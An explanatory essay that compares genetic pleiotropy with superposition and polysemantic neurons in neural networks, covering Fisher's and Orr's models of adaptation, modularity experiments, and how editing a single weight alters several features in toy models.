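# Superposition and polysemantic neurons as a neural-network analogue of pleiotropy

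## What are pleiotropy, superposition and polysemantic neurons?

In genetics, pleiotropy occurs when one gene or mutation affects more than one trait. It matters for evolution because a mutation that improves one trait may damage another. Similarly, a trained artificial neural network stores many pieces of information in the same numerical parameters, so a change meant for one behaviour can alter others. One form of this sharing is the polysemantic neuron, a unit that responds to several unrelated properties of the input. Another is superposition, in which a network represents more such properties than it has dimensions. Superposition can make neurons polysemantic, but so can other factors.

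### Pleiotropy in biology

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a product, usually a protein, and a mutation is a change in the DNA. A trait is any observable or measurable characteristic of an organism, such as height or the level of a substance in the blood. The disease phenylketonuria is a standard example of pleiotropy. Mutations in the gene for one enzyme, phenylalanine hydroxylase, impair the conversion of the amino acid phenylalanine to tyrosine, and untreated patients have both disturbed nervous function and altered skin pigmentation.

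Pleiotropy is defined sometimes as one gene affecting several traits and sometimes as one mutation affecting several traits. Geiler-Samerotte, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping*, hold that people mean the mutation even when they write "gene". Two mutations in the same gene might each affect a single, different trait, in which case the gene would be pleiotropic but neither mutation would be. The mutation is the more useful unit for a comparison with neural networks, because that comparison concerns the effects of a single change.

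Geneticists also distinguish two ways a mutation can affect a second trait. In vertical pleiotropy, the mutation affects one trait, which in turn affects the other. For example, a variant that raises LDL cholesterol also raises the risk of coronary artery disease, because cholesterol promotes the disease. In horizontal pleiotropy, the mutation affects both traits by separate routes. *HOPS* (Jordan, Verbanck and Do, 2019) turns this distinction into a statistical criterion. If cholesterol causes heart disease, then any variant that raises cholesterol should also raise the risk of heart disease, so effects on the two traits should correlate across the genome. A variant whose effects depart from that pattern is horizontally pleiotropic.

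A single-letter DNA change in the gene EDAR, common in East Asian and Indigenous American populations, may be a human case of horizontal pleiotropy. Carriers are more likely to have straight hair, more sweat glands and shovel-shaped upper incisors, and mice with the same variant have more densely branched mammary glands (Coletta, Hlusko and colleagues, 2021, *Association of EDARV370A with breast density and metabolic syndrome in Latinos*). The case looks horizontal because straight hair does not cause shovel-shaped teeth. But the same receptor influences the development of all these tissues, and Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues also count effects that share an underlying factor as vertical pleiotropy, which is why they classify phenylketonuria as vertical.

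Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues used a test that avoids some of this argument over labels. Cells of a yeast clone share one genome, so if two traits still vary together from cell to cell, genetic differences do not cause the link. The researchers measured cell shape in hundreds of thousands of yeast cells, compared the correlations within clones with those between genetically different strains, and attributed the excess between strains to horizontal pleiotropy. They found plenty of both horizontal and vertical pleiotropy. The correlations also shifted with the environment, the genetic background and the stage of cell division, so a mutation with few effects in one setting may have other effects in a different setting.

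Horizontal pleiotropy can arise from crowding alone. Jordan and colleagues scored genetic variants across 372 traits in the UK Biobank, a large database of British volunteers, and found horizontal pleiotropy throughout the genome. Most of it arose because each trait involves so many variants. By one estimate, about a tenth of the independent locations in the genome influence height. If as many locations influence each of many other traits, some must influence several traits by chance. After correcting for this overlap, Jordan and colleagues found no excess pleiotropy. Crowding is also the central idea in the theory of superposition.

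### Weights, neurons and features

A neural network is a sequence of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts; large language models have billions of them. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input, so they change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same. A neuron is one position in a layer, where the network computes a weighted sum of incoming activations and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

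Current language models mostly use an architecture called the transformer. It cuts text into short pieces called tokens and carries a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each of them. Successive layers add to this running vector. Some of them, the attention layers, move information between tokens. The others are MLP layers (the letters stand for "multilayer perceptron"), which process each token separately with two weight matrices. Leaving out small constant terms, an MLP layer computes

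$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector, often to about four times its length, and each entry of the longer list is a neuron. The matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ brings the result back to the original length, and the layer adds it to the running vector. Each neuron thus owns one row of $W_{\text{in}}$, which fixes the inputs that activate it, and one column of $W_{\text{out}}$, which fixes its contribution when active. If someone changes a number in that column, the output changes on every input that activates the neuron, whatever the input is about.

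The pieces of information that a network represents need not correspond to individual neurons. Most current work on the subject builds on *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which describes a network as representing features, or properties of the input, as directions in the space of activations. Each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$. When several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$ Early support came from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is near the vector for "queen", as if gender were a direction.

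The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three options: any function of the input, any property that humans can interpret, or any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They lean towards the last but concede that it is slightly circular.

They also reserve the word "neuron" for layers whose individual coordinates are special. In the hidden layer of an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. The running vector of a transformer has no such preferred axes.

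### Why superposition pays

A space of $m$ dimensions can fit only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit many more at nearly right angles, a number that can grow exponentially with $m$. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so its feature directions cannot all be at right angles. The overlap between directions causes interference, in which one active feature makes others appear slightly active too.

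Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to find out when this drawback is worth accepting. Each network receives a list $x$ of $n$ artificial features, compresses it to a shorter list $h = Wx$ of $m$ numbers, and computes a reconstruction $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$, where $b$ is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Training penalises squared errors more heavily for more important features. Each feature is absent with probability $S$, called its sparsity.

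With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on the sparsity $S$. When all features were usually present, the network represented the two most important features in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

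Two features in one dimension show why. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, which causes an error nearly every time the dropped feature occurs, or it can keep both by pointing them in opposite directions along the line. If it keeps both and only one is present, the reading for the absent one is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, and both readings are correct. Errors arise only when the two features occur together and cancel, which happens one time in a hundred if each occurs independently one time in ten.

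The same reasoning extends to many features. As sparsity rises, inputs with at most one active feature account for a growing share of the total error. On those inputs, negative overlap adds no error, and a slightly negative bias can cancel small positive overlap. When the researchers varied sparsity and importance in the two-feature case, the model switched abruptly from dropping a feature to sharing a dimension, like a phase change in physics. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

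These results come from toy networks on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far they generalise. Reviewers still disagree about large models. *Representational Capacity* (2026) finds direct evidence of superposition in work at the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers extracted millions of interpretable features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. That is far more than the number of dimensions in the model's activation vectors, so the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal. However, the researchers extracted them with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary whose size the researchers choose. The count therefore proves superposition only if the model itself uses most of the recovered directions. Anthropic's paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026),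 credits the toy models with showing that superposition occurs in at least some situations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes it as a hypothesis for large language models. The hypothesis is the leading explanation and has good support, but nobody has counted a large model's features independently of the tool that finds them.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

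Polysemantic neurons, by contrast, can be observed. For example, a neuron in a vision model may fire for both poetry and dice. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses the term only for neurons that respond to many unrelated features, as distinct from "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to many types of feature, related or not. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features, so superposition leads to polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, because they can arise in at least three other ways.

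Features can fail to line up with single neurons even when there are few enough of them to have orthogonal directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises 2024 results by Lecomte and colleagues, who studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random starting weights sometimes put several features on the same neuron, and penalties or noise during training then kept them there. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports the same outcome in a small trained network. It suggests that training is more likely to settle on a solution with overlapping sets of neurons because there are far more of these than solutions with separate sets. Sometimes the computation itself relies on mixing features. For example, a layer can multiply $x$ by $y$ by computing $(x+y)^2/4$ and subtracting $(x-y)^2/4$. Its neurons then respond to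 both numbers, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the layer has room to represent them separately.

A network may also represent a feature by something other than a direction. *Polytope Lens* reports that scaling up the activations of one layer in an image classifier changed the content of later layers, even though scaling leaves every direction unchanged. A network that memorises arbitrary data might use its neurons somewhat like the digits of a code, with each neuron active for many unrelated inputs and no underlying features. Theorists have constructed such networks by hand, but the constructions often need extremely large or small weights that ordinary training is unlikely to produce.

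The difference matters to anyone who wants to change a network. If the features are orthogonal but not aligned with the neurons, a suitable rotation of the axes separates them completely, and an engineer could alter the response to one feature without affecting the rest. No rotation can do this for features in superposition. A list of what a neuron responds to is not enough to distinguish the two cases. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, demonstrating superposition requires showing that the feature directions are not orthogonal and that the layer has more recoverable features than neurons.

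What counts as "unrelated" in the definition also depends on what the observer knows. If a neuron tracked the entropy of a physical system, its activation would increase with temperature and also when two gases mixed, so it would look polysemantic to anyone who had not studied thermodynamics. Similarly, in genetics, Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues describe a tomato mutation that causes both uniform ripening and poor taste. It seemed to be an example of horizontal pleiotropy until biologists learned that the gene promotes chloroplast development, which affects both colour and sugar.

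### How the terms correspond

| Genetics | Neural network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | A weight, or a larger component such as a neuron or a weight matrix | A gene has a product of its own; a single weight has no function apart from the weights around it |
| Trait | A behaviour, such as answering one kind of question correctly | Neither has an agreed unit |
| Mutation | A weight change, made by an edit or a training step | Mutations arise without regard to their benefit; training computes each change from the network's errors and usually moves very many weights at once |
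| Horizontal pleiotropy | A side effect that arises because unrelated features or facts overlap | Overlap between directions is a matter of degree |
| Vertical pleiotropy | A ripple effect: a change in one fact that logically requires a change in another | A logical link between two facts need not exist as a causal link inside the network |

The top row of the table is the weakest comparison. A neuron, with its row and column of weights, resembles a gene more closely than a single weight does because it has a recognisable input and output, but a feature may be spread over many neurons. Features have no row in the table. They come between weights and behaviours, much as the conversion of phenylalanine comes between a gene and the symptoms of a disease.

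Behaviour has no standard unit, so the number of side effects an edit appears to have depends on how one divides behaviour up. A model that begins to answer in French could be said to have changed one behaviour or thousands. Biologists have not solved the equivalent problem for traits. *Populations, Traits, and Their Spatial Structure in Humans* treats even height as an arbitrary observation that can be broken down into femur length, growth hormone production and other components. The way researchers group traits can greatly change how much pleiotropy they find. Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, compare two earlier analyses of UK Biobank data. One grouped traits by broad domain and found signs of pleiotropy in more than half of the human genome. The other grouped them by how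 strongly they correlate and found signs in 5.4%. Likewise, a claim that an edit to a network damaged "few" or "many" other behaviours means little without a list of the behaviours tested.

The correspondence is still close enough to raise a testable question. Some evolutionary theory predicts a "cost of complexity", meaning that adaptation slows as the number of traits under selection grows. If shared weights act as pleiotropic genes do in that theory, then a targeted change to a network should either damage other behaviours or require extra work to protect them, and the damage or extra work should increase with the number of behaviours that share the weights.

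## How does pleiotropy slow evolution, and what limits it?

The argument that pleiotropy slows adaptation goes back to a model that Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, sketched in about a page of a 1930 book. Biologists often cited the model but rarely used it until the 1990s. It has since become a common tool for studying adaptation, as Tenaillon explains in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (2014).

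### Fisher's geometric model

Fisher treated an organism as a point in a space with $n$ axes, one for each independent trait. The optimum is the point where every trait has its best value. Fitness, roughly an organism's expected number of offspring, falls as the distance $z$ from the optimum grows. A mutation moves the organism a distance $r$ in a random direction. This direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to an axis, so every mutation changes every trait at least a little. Biologists call this assumption universal pleiotropy.

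A mutation helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum. If $\theta$ is the angle between the mutation and the straight line to the optimum, the new distance $z'$ satisfies

$$z'^2 = z^2 - 2zr\cos\theta + r^2$$

so the mutation helps only when $\cos\theta > r/2z$. Pointing roughly the right way is not enough, because the mutation also moves the organism sideways, and the forward movement has to make up for that.

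With three traits, $\cos\theta$ is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and the chance of improvement is $\tfrac12(1 - r/2z)$. With many traits, a random direction is nearly always close to perpendicular to the useful one. The values of $\cos\theta$ then cluster around zero with a spread of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and $\sqrt{n}\cos\theta$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution. In simulations that accompany the derivation in *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), the approximation is already very good at ten traits. It gives

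$$P(\text{improvement}) \approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2z}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

Suppose that a mutation's size is a tenth of the distance to the optimum, so $r/z = 0.1$. The chance that it helps is 0.475 with three traits, about 0.40 with 25, 0.31 with 100 and 0.006 with 2,500. The decline is smaller for much smaller mutations, because the chance approaches one half as $r$ approaches zero, whatever the number of traits. Fisher concluded that adaptation proceeds by many very small changes.

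This geometry, which also makes superposition possible, means that hardly any of a random mutation's movement goes towards the optimum. Nearly all of it disturbs traits that may already have been fine.

### Orr's cost of complexity

The speed of adaptation depends on how likely mutations are to help and on how likely the helpful ones are to spread. A new mutation begins in a single individual, and even a helpful one usually disappears by chance. The probability that a helpful mutation spreads to the whole population, or "fixes", is about twice its fitness advantage. Motoo Kimura used this to correct Fisher. Very small mutations often help, but they help so little that the population usually loses them, so mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation.

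H. Allen Orr combined the two calculations. If time is counted in mutations, the distance to the optimum shrinks at the rate

$$-\frac{dz}{dt} \approx \frac{2r^2}{n}\,M(x)\,z, \qquad x = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2z}$$

$$M(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_x^\infty (y-x)^2 e^{-y^2/2}\,dy$$

The factor $1/n$ arises because a mutation's movement towards the optimum is typically of order $r/\sqrt{n}$, and this distance enters the rate of adaptation twice. A smaller movement makes the mutation less likely to fix and moves the population less if it does. The function $M(x)$ also falls as $x$ grows, partly because fewer mutations are beneficial. The rate of adaptation therefore declines at least as fast as $1/n$, and Orr (2000) concluded in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity* that complexity slows adaptation considerably more than Fisher's analysis suggested.

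The formula shows how much larger. The table again uses $r/z = 0.1$.

| Number of traits | Chance that a mutation helps | Rate of adaptation, relative to 25 traits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.31 | about 1/6 |
| 2,500 | 0.006 | about 1/27,000 |

As the number of traits $n$ rises from 25 to 2,500, the chance that a mutation is beneficial falls by a factor of about 65, and the rate of adaptation falls by a factor of about 27,000. Smaller mutations would make this decline less steep. The most effective mutation size always corresponds to a value of $x$ just under 1, so it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but even at that size the rate falls as $1/n^2$.

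These figures depend on a stationary optimum. Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014), in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, studied populations tracking a gradually changing environment and found that more complex organisms adapt by larger steps, the reverse of the classical result. Larger steps do not mean faster adaptation, however. The model assumes that a mutation's typical effect on each trait stays the same when traits are added, so its total size grows with $n$. The mutations that fixed also often pushed other traits away from their best values, so their side effects still reduced fitness.

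### How many traits do mutations affect?

Universal pleiotropy is the assumption most open to doubt. If pleiotropy is restricted, meaning that each mutation affects only a limited subset of traits, complexity slows adaptation less than in Orr's model, according to a review by Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019), *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*.

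The benefit of restricting each mutation to fewer traits depends on where the organism is poorly adapted. Suppose 2,500 traits fall into 100 separate groups of 25, and each mutation moves the traits of one group by the same total distance as before. If the organism is equally far from the optimum in every group, the restriction doesn't help. Each mutation disturbs fewer traits, but there is also less to correct within its group, and the two effects cancel exactly in the formula.

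If only one group is out of place, one mutation in a hundred lands in that group, but 40% of those help, and they help much more than before. Adaptation is about 275 times as fast as under universal pleiotropy. The factor $1/n$ remains because most mutations still land in the wrong group and do harm. This second case is the closer parallel to knowledge editing, in which an engineer wants to correct one wrong answer without changing the others.

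Evidence from real organisms suggests that pleiotropy is restricted. Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010) analysed large collections of mutants in yeast, nematode worms and mice. Most mutations affected only a small fraction of the measured traits, and very few affected many. Genes that influenced more traits also tended to affect each one more strongly, as Jones recounts in *on the origin of complexity*.

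The second finding also changes Orr's calculation. If the effect per trait grows with the number of traits, the total size $r$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, so the factor $r^2/n$ rises with $n$ while $M(x)$ falls. Their product can therefore peak at an intermediate $n$. Wang, Liao and Zhang concluded that organisms of intermediate complexity adapt fastest, and that pleiotropy may have promoted complexity. As Fisher argued, a smaller share of mutations helps a complex organism, but those that do help bring a larger gain and are more likely to fix.

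Counts of affected traits depend on how they are measured. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues measured 167 features of cell shape in 374 yeast strains descended from a cross between a strain from soil near an oak tree and one from a wine barrel. They found 41 locations in the genome that influenced at least one feature. The median location influenced five features, similar to the number in the knockout studies in yeast and mice, and the most pleiotropic influenced 73.

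They nevertheless warn that the low median doesn't prove pleiotropy is restricted. A study can detect only effects above some statistical threshold, so the data could look the same if every location affected every feature, but mostly too weakly to detect. Pleiotropy can also be overestimated, because one location can contain several genes that each affect different features, and correlated features may not deserve separate counts. The researchers checked for multiple genes at some of the most pleiotropic locations by swapping individual genes between the two parent strains, and confirmed that a single gene could alter many features.

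Pleiotropy is also uneven in other organisms. Zou, Sriswasdi and colleagues (2008), in *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early Embryogenesis*, analysed the defects that appear in worm embryos when single genes are silenced. Pleiotropy was common among the genes involved, but few were highly pleiotropic. Zou and colleagues proposed that the genes form partly overlapping modules, connected by the pleiotropic ones. In humans, *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* links 64% of 8,285 disease-associated genes to more than one disease, with an average of 4.45 diseases per gene and a maximum of 148.

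The human figures are upper bounds because they include cases in which one disease leads to another. They have also risen steeply as geneticists have carried out more studies, which supports the warning about weak effects. But an effect too weak to measure can also be too weak to matter to evolution. A mutation whose fitness effect is smaller than about one divided by the population size behaves almost as if it had no effect. To adapt faster, a population needs most side effects to be small, and the data are consistent with that even if few are exactly zero.

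### Restricted pleiotropy in evolved neural networks

None of this explains how restricted pleiotropy arises, and Fisher's model cannot explain it because the model fixes the number of traits in advance. In *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon (2011) let pleiotropy evolve. Their organisms were small neural networks whose weights changed only by random mutation and selection, without gradient training. The experiment therefore connects the two fields unusually directly, although Le Nagard and colleagues meant the networks as models of gene regulation.

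Each network had one input, one output and 4, 6, 9, 14 or 19 nodes. Every node received signals from the input and all earlier nodes. The researchers fed in 100 values spread evenly between −1 and 1 and compared the 100 outputs, which served as traits, with a target curve. The targets were Legendre polynomials of order 2 to 8, which bend more often as the order rises, so higher orders were harder to match. Fitness fell exponentially with the squared error.

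Each population consisted of 500 asexually reproducing networks that started with the same random weights. In each generation, a network had a 1% chance that one of its weights would shift by a small random amount. Fitter networks left more descendants. The researchers ran 30 to 80 populations for each combination of network size and target, until fitness reached 0.99 or at least 10 million generations had passed. They excluded networks that never reached a fitness of 0.15 from the analysis. Larger networks reached this threshold more often on hard targets. At order 8, 82% of networks with 19 nodes reached it, compared with 29% of those with four.

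To measure pleiotropy, the researchers mutated each weight 100 times and recorded the average squared change in each of the 100 outputs. They converted these changes into an effective number of affected traits,

$$\text{pleiotropy} = \frac{100}{1 + \text{CV}^2}$$

where CV is the standard deviation of the 100 changes divided by their mean. A weight that moves all outputs equally scores 100. One that moves three outputs equally and leaves the rest alone scores 3.

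Demanding targets produced networks with lower average pleiotropy and more independent ways of varying. In the simplest networks, mutations moved most of the outputs together. Such a network can shift or stretch its whole curve, but it cannot correct one bend without distorting the others. Among 50 networks with 19 nodes that evolved towards the order-4 target, none exceeded a fitness of 40% until its average pleiotropy had fallen below 45. Pleiotropy at that level is only relatively restricted, since a weight with a score of 45 still affects the equivalent of almost half the curve.

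The networks also tended to be modular, meaning that particular groups of weights affected particular groups of outputs. Of 1,368 networks, 1,296 were significantly more modular, at the 5% level, than random arrangements with the same number of links between weights and outputs. Le Nagard and colleagues treat this count cautiously because they had not worked out the statistical properties of their modularity score. Modularity and pleiotropy were only moderately correlated, so modules explain at most part of the restriction.

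Another experiment tested whether the extra independence caused the higher fitness or merely accompanied it. The researchers rejected every mutation that would have raised a network's number of independent dimensions above a set limit. Networks with lower limits reached a lower maximum fitness.

Independence also raised the genetic load, a loss of fitness that persists once a population has settled near its optimum. In a finite population, slightly harmful mutations sometimes fix by chance, and selection has more to maintain when more traits can drift separately. The effect of this load appeared when the researchers switched networks that had evolved on the order-8 target to the easier order-4 target. The networks' complexity gradually fell to the level typical of those that had evolved only on the easier target.

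This supports only part of the case for restricted pleiotropy. Orr's argument is about the speed of adaptation, whereas Le Nagard and colleagues found that restricted pleiotropy raised the highest fitness a network could reach. They did not test whether the more complex networks adapted faster.

### Connection costs and new tasks

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) address the speed of evolution with an experiment. They evolved small networks that took eight pixels as input and had to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and right halves. They selected one group of populations only for correct answers and the other also for short, sparse wiring, although this second criterion counted in only a quarter of the comparisons between networks. They ran each treatment 50 times, with populations of 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations.

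Penalising connections made the networks more modular. A standard modularity score, which compares the number of connections within modules with the number expected by chance, had a median of 0.42 with the penalty and 0.18 without it. The best network placed the left and right inputs in different modules in 56% of the runs with the penalty and in none of the runs without it. The sparser networks also performed slightly better, possibly because they had fewer parameters to optimise.

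The researchers then took networks that could perfectly detect whether patterns appeared on both sides, and changed the task to detecting whether a pattern appeared on either side. The networks took a median of 3 generations to adapt with a connection cost and 65 without. When the task changed from "either" to "both", the medians were 12 with the cost and 222.5 without.

That advantage is large, but the test favoured modular networks. The new task kept the same two subproblems and changed only how their answers had to be combined, so a network with separate left and right modules could keep both and alter the last step. A task that cut across the modules might have given a smaller advantage or none. Clune and colleagues also measured modularity in the wiring, whereas Le Nagard and colleagues counted how many behaviours each mutation altered. Even so, the result shows that a penalty on connections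 can produce a modular structure without any selection for the ability to adapt. Training methods that push language models towards sparse weights apply a similar pressure.

### Modularity and the path of adaptation

*Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy, 2026) complicates the idea that modular organisms simply adapt better. It models two traits, one under stronger selection than the other. Nearly every mutation affects both traits in the pleiotropic version of the model, while each mutation affects only one in the modular version.

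Pleiotropic populations followed the fitness gradient, the direction in which fitness rises most steeply. Each trait's distance from its best value shrank exponentially, but at a different rate, so the strongly selected trait moved further ahead in relative terms. Mutations occurred in every direction, and selection favoured those closest to the gradient. Gradient training computes such a direction explicitly, while in these populations it emerged from blind mutation and selection.

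Modular populations did not follow the gradient. As a module improves, it has fewer helpful mutations left and each brings a smaller benefit, so its progress slows and the other module can catch up. Eventually a helpful mutation in either module brings the same benefit, and from then on both traits improve in a fixed proportion. Kim and colleagues call this state module-selection balance. If selection on the second trait is four times as strong as on the first, the second trait's remaining distance from the optimum settles at a quarter of the first trait's.

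Before the balance is reached, one module may make no progress. In a large asexual population, many helpful mutations arise at once and the lineages that carry them compete. Those with the largest benefit win, so a module stalls if the mutations that would improve it have smaller benefits. An earlier experiment showed this in *Escherichia coli* with defects in the machinery that builds proteins. Selection sometimes failed to repair these defects although helpful mutations were available. An organism with a stalled module can be fit in its current environment but poorly adapted to a new one.

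Kim and colleagues' model shows that separating the effects of mutations changes which traits improve first, and that some of these changes are unwelcome. It leaves open whether modularity speeds up adaptation overall, because they did not ask which design selection would favour, and because a model with only two traits has almost none of the slowdown that Orr described.

Their evidence from living populations is indirect. They reanalysed data from a laboratory experiment in which *E. coli* adapted to constant conditions for 60,000 generations. If a few modules improve first and the rest follow, mutations should concentrate in a small set of genes at first and then spread more widely. In six populations with 1,464 mutations in genes, the effective number of genes that carried mutations rose from about 55 to about 85 by generation 17,500, then stayed roughly level. That fits the prediction,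 but the data cover genes, not traits, and the same broadening might occur if the bacteria had used up the most beneficial mutations in a few genes.

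## Does superposition make each weight affect many behaviours?

How much pleiotropy slows evolution depends on how many traits each mutation affects. In a neural network, the corresponding quantity is the number of behaviours each weight affects. Superposition does not necessarily make this number large. Unrelated features that share a neuron should also share some of its weights, but not necessarily most of them, and a shared weight can have effects too small to matter.

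### From shared neurons to shared weights

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* describes a small trained network with 16 true-or-false inputs, 16 neurons and one output. The inputs form eight pairs, and the correct answer is "true" if both members of at least one pair are true. Neuron 4 is polysemantic, since it responds to four of the eight pairs. These pairs share the neuron but not the weights leading into it, because each of those weights comes from one input and each input belongs to one pair. Changing the weight from input 3 to neuron 4 can only matter when input 3 is true. However, all four pairs share the weight leading out of neuron 4.

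Even the incoming weight has side effects. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs, but both activate neurons 0 and 4. When only these two inputs are true, the correct answer is "false", but the two neurons push the output towards "true". A neuron with a negative outgoing weight has to offset them. A stronger weight from input 3 to neuron 4 would make the wrong answer more likely.

In this network, every input arrives separately. Inside a large language model, however, the vector that enters a layer probably holds more features than it has dimensions. Each coordinate then carries part of many features, and a weight that multiplies that coordinate acts on all of them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue more generally in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that if two layers both hold features in superposition, the weights between those features must be in superposition too.

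### Five features in two dimensions

In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks, five features have directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart in a plane. Here the features are numbered in order around the circle, with feature 1 on the horizontal axis, so that $W_1 = (1, 0)$. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features two steps apart.

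To read feature 1, the network takes the dot product of the activation vector $h$ with a read-out vector, which is initially equal to $W_1$. Suppose an engineer lengthens the read-out vector by $\delta$ along its own direction. The reading then changes by $\delta\, W_1 \cdot h$. If feature $j$ alone is present at strength 1, then $h = W_j$, and the change is

$$\delta\cos\big(72^\circ (j-1)\big) = \delta \times (1,\; 0.31,\; -0.81,\; -0.81,\; 0.31) \quad\text{for } j = 1,\ldots,5$$

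Because feature 1 lies on the horizontal axis, the engineer has changed a single weight, but the network now responds differently to all five features. The same numbers apply if the engineer adds $\delta W_1$ to the activation vector. The reading of feature 1 rises by $\delta$, its two neighbours' readings each rise by $0.31\delta$, and the other two each fall by $0.81\delta$.

The ReLU and the bias hide part of this. The table shows the final output for feature 1 when one feature is present at a time, with $\delta = 0.2$ and a bias of −0.31, which is just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours.

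| Feature present | Change before the ReLU | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.20 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 2 or 5 (neighbours) | +0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 3 or 4 | −0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The larger side effect disappears because the readings for features 3 and 4 were already negative. The smaller one still reaches the output. A more negative bias would block it but would also weaken the response to feature 1. If the engineer had shortened the read-out vector instead, these inputs would have shown no side effects, since every output that was zero would have stayed at zero.

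Side effects that the ReLU hides can reappear when features occur together. When features 1 and 2 are both present, lengthening feature 1's read-out vector raises its output by 0.26, instead of the 0.20 when feature 1 is present alone. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the edit has no effect because the two features nearly cancel, and the network fails to detect feature 1 both before and after the edit.

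As in the two-feature case, sparsity makes such collisions rare. If each of the five features is present independently in 10% of inputs, two or more occur together in 8% of inputs. If each is present in 1%, that figure falls to 0.1%.

However, the example with five features makes the problem look easier than it is, because a large model may have many features active at once even if each is rare. If $k$ features of equal strength are active in $m$ dimensions and their directions are random, the interference in any one reading is typically about $\sqrt{k/m}$ of a feature's own strength. For 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.16. An edit's side effect on one particular feature will therefore rarely be noticeable, but many features together will nearly always cause a faint disturbance.

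There is some evidence that such calculations are relevant to large models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) shows that superposition can make a model's error fall as a power of its size for a wide range of data structures, and suggests that this may help explain why language models improve so regularly as they grow. However, this result concerns total error and does not measure how many behaviours a single weight affects.

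### Possible, measurable and unrelated effects

The claim that a weight affects many behaviours can mean that changing the weight could alter many outputs, that changing it measurably alters many outputs, or that the outputs it alters are unrelated. Each meaning needs different evidence.

The structure of a dense network almost guarantees that a weight can alter many outputs. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer that represents each token by a vector of 256 numbers. Each of those numbers contributes to the scores of all 4,096 possible next tokens. Changing one number in a token's vector can therefore shift every prediction that follows that token, whether or not the model uses superposition.

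Pleiotropy is a problem for someone editing a network only if a weight's effects are measurable and the behaviours it affects are unrelated. The effects are measurable if they are large enough and later steps don't filter out too much of them. Whether the behaviours are unrelated is partly a matter of judgement, because there is no standard way to divide behaviour into units.

### Most weights matter little, and a few matter enormously

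One way to measure a weight's effect is to set it to zero. Engineers do this to many weights at once to make models smaller, a technique called pruning. According to *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026), earlier work by Jaiswal and colleagues showed that 30–50% of the weights in pretrained transformers can be removed without retraining, but that performance collapsed quickly beyond a certain threshold.

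Pruning results show that most weights have little effect on average performance, but such a weight may still have a large effect on a rare behaviour. For example, removing a weight might raise the loss, or prediction error, by one nat on only one token in a million. The model would then give the correct token a probability about 2.7 times smaller in those rare cases, but the average loss would rise by only a millionth of a nat.

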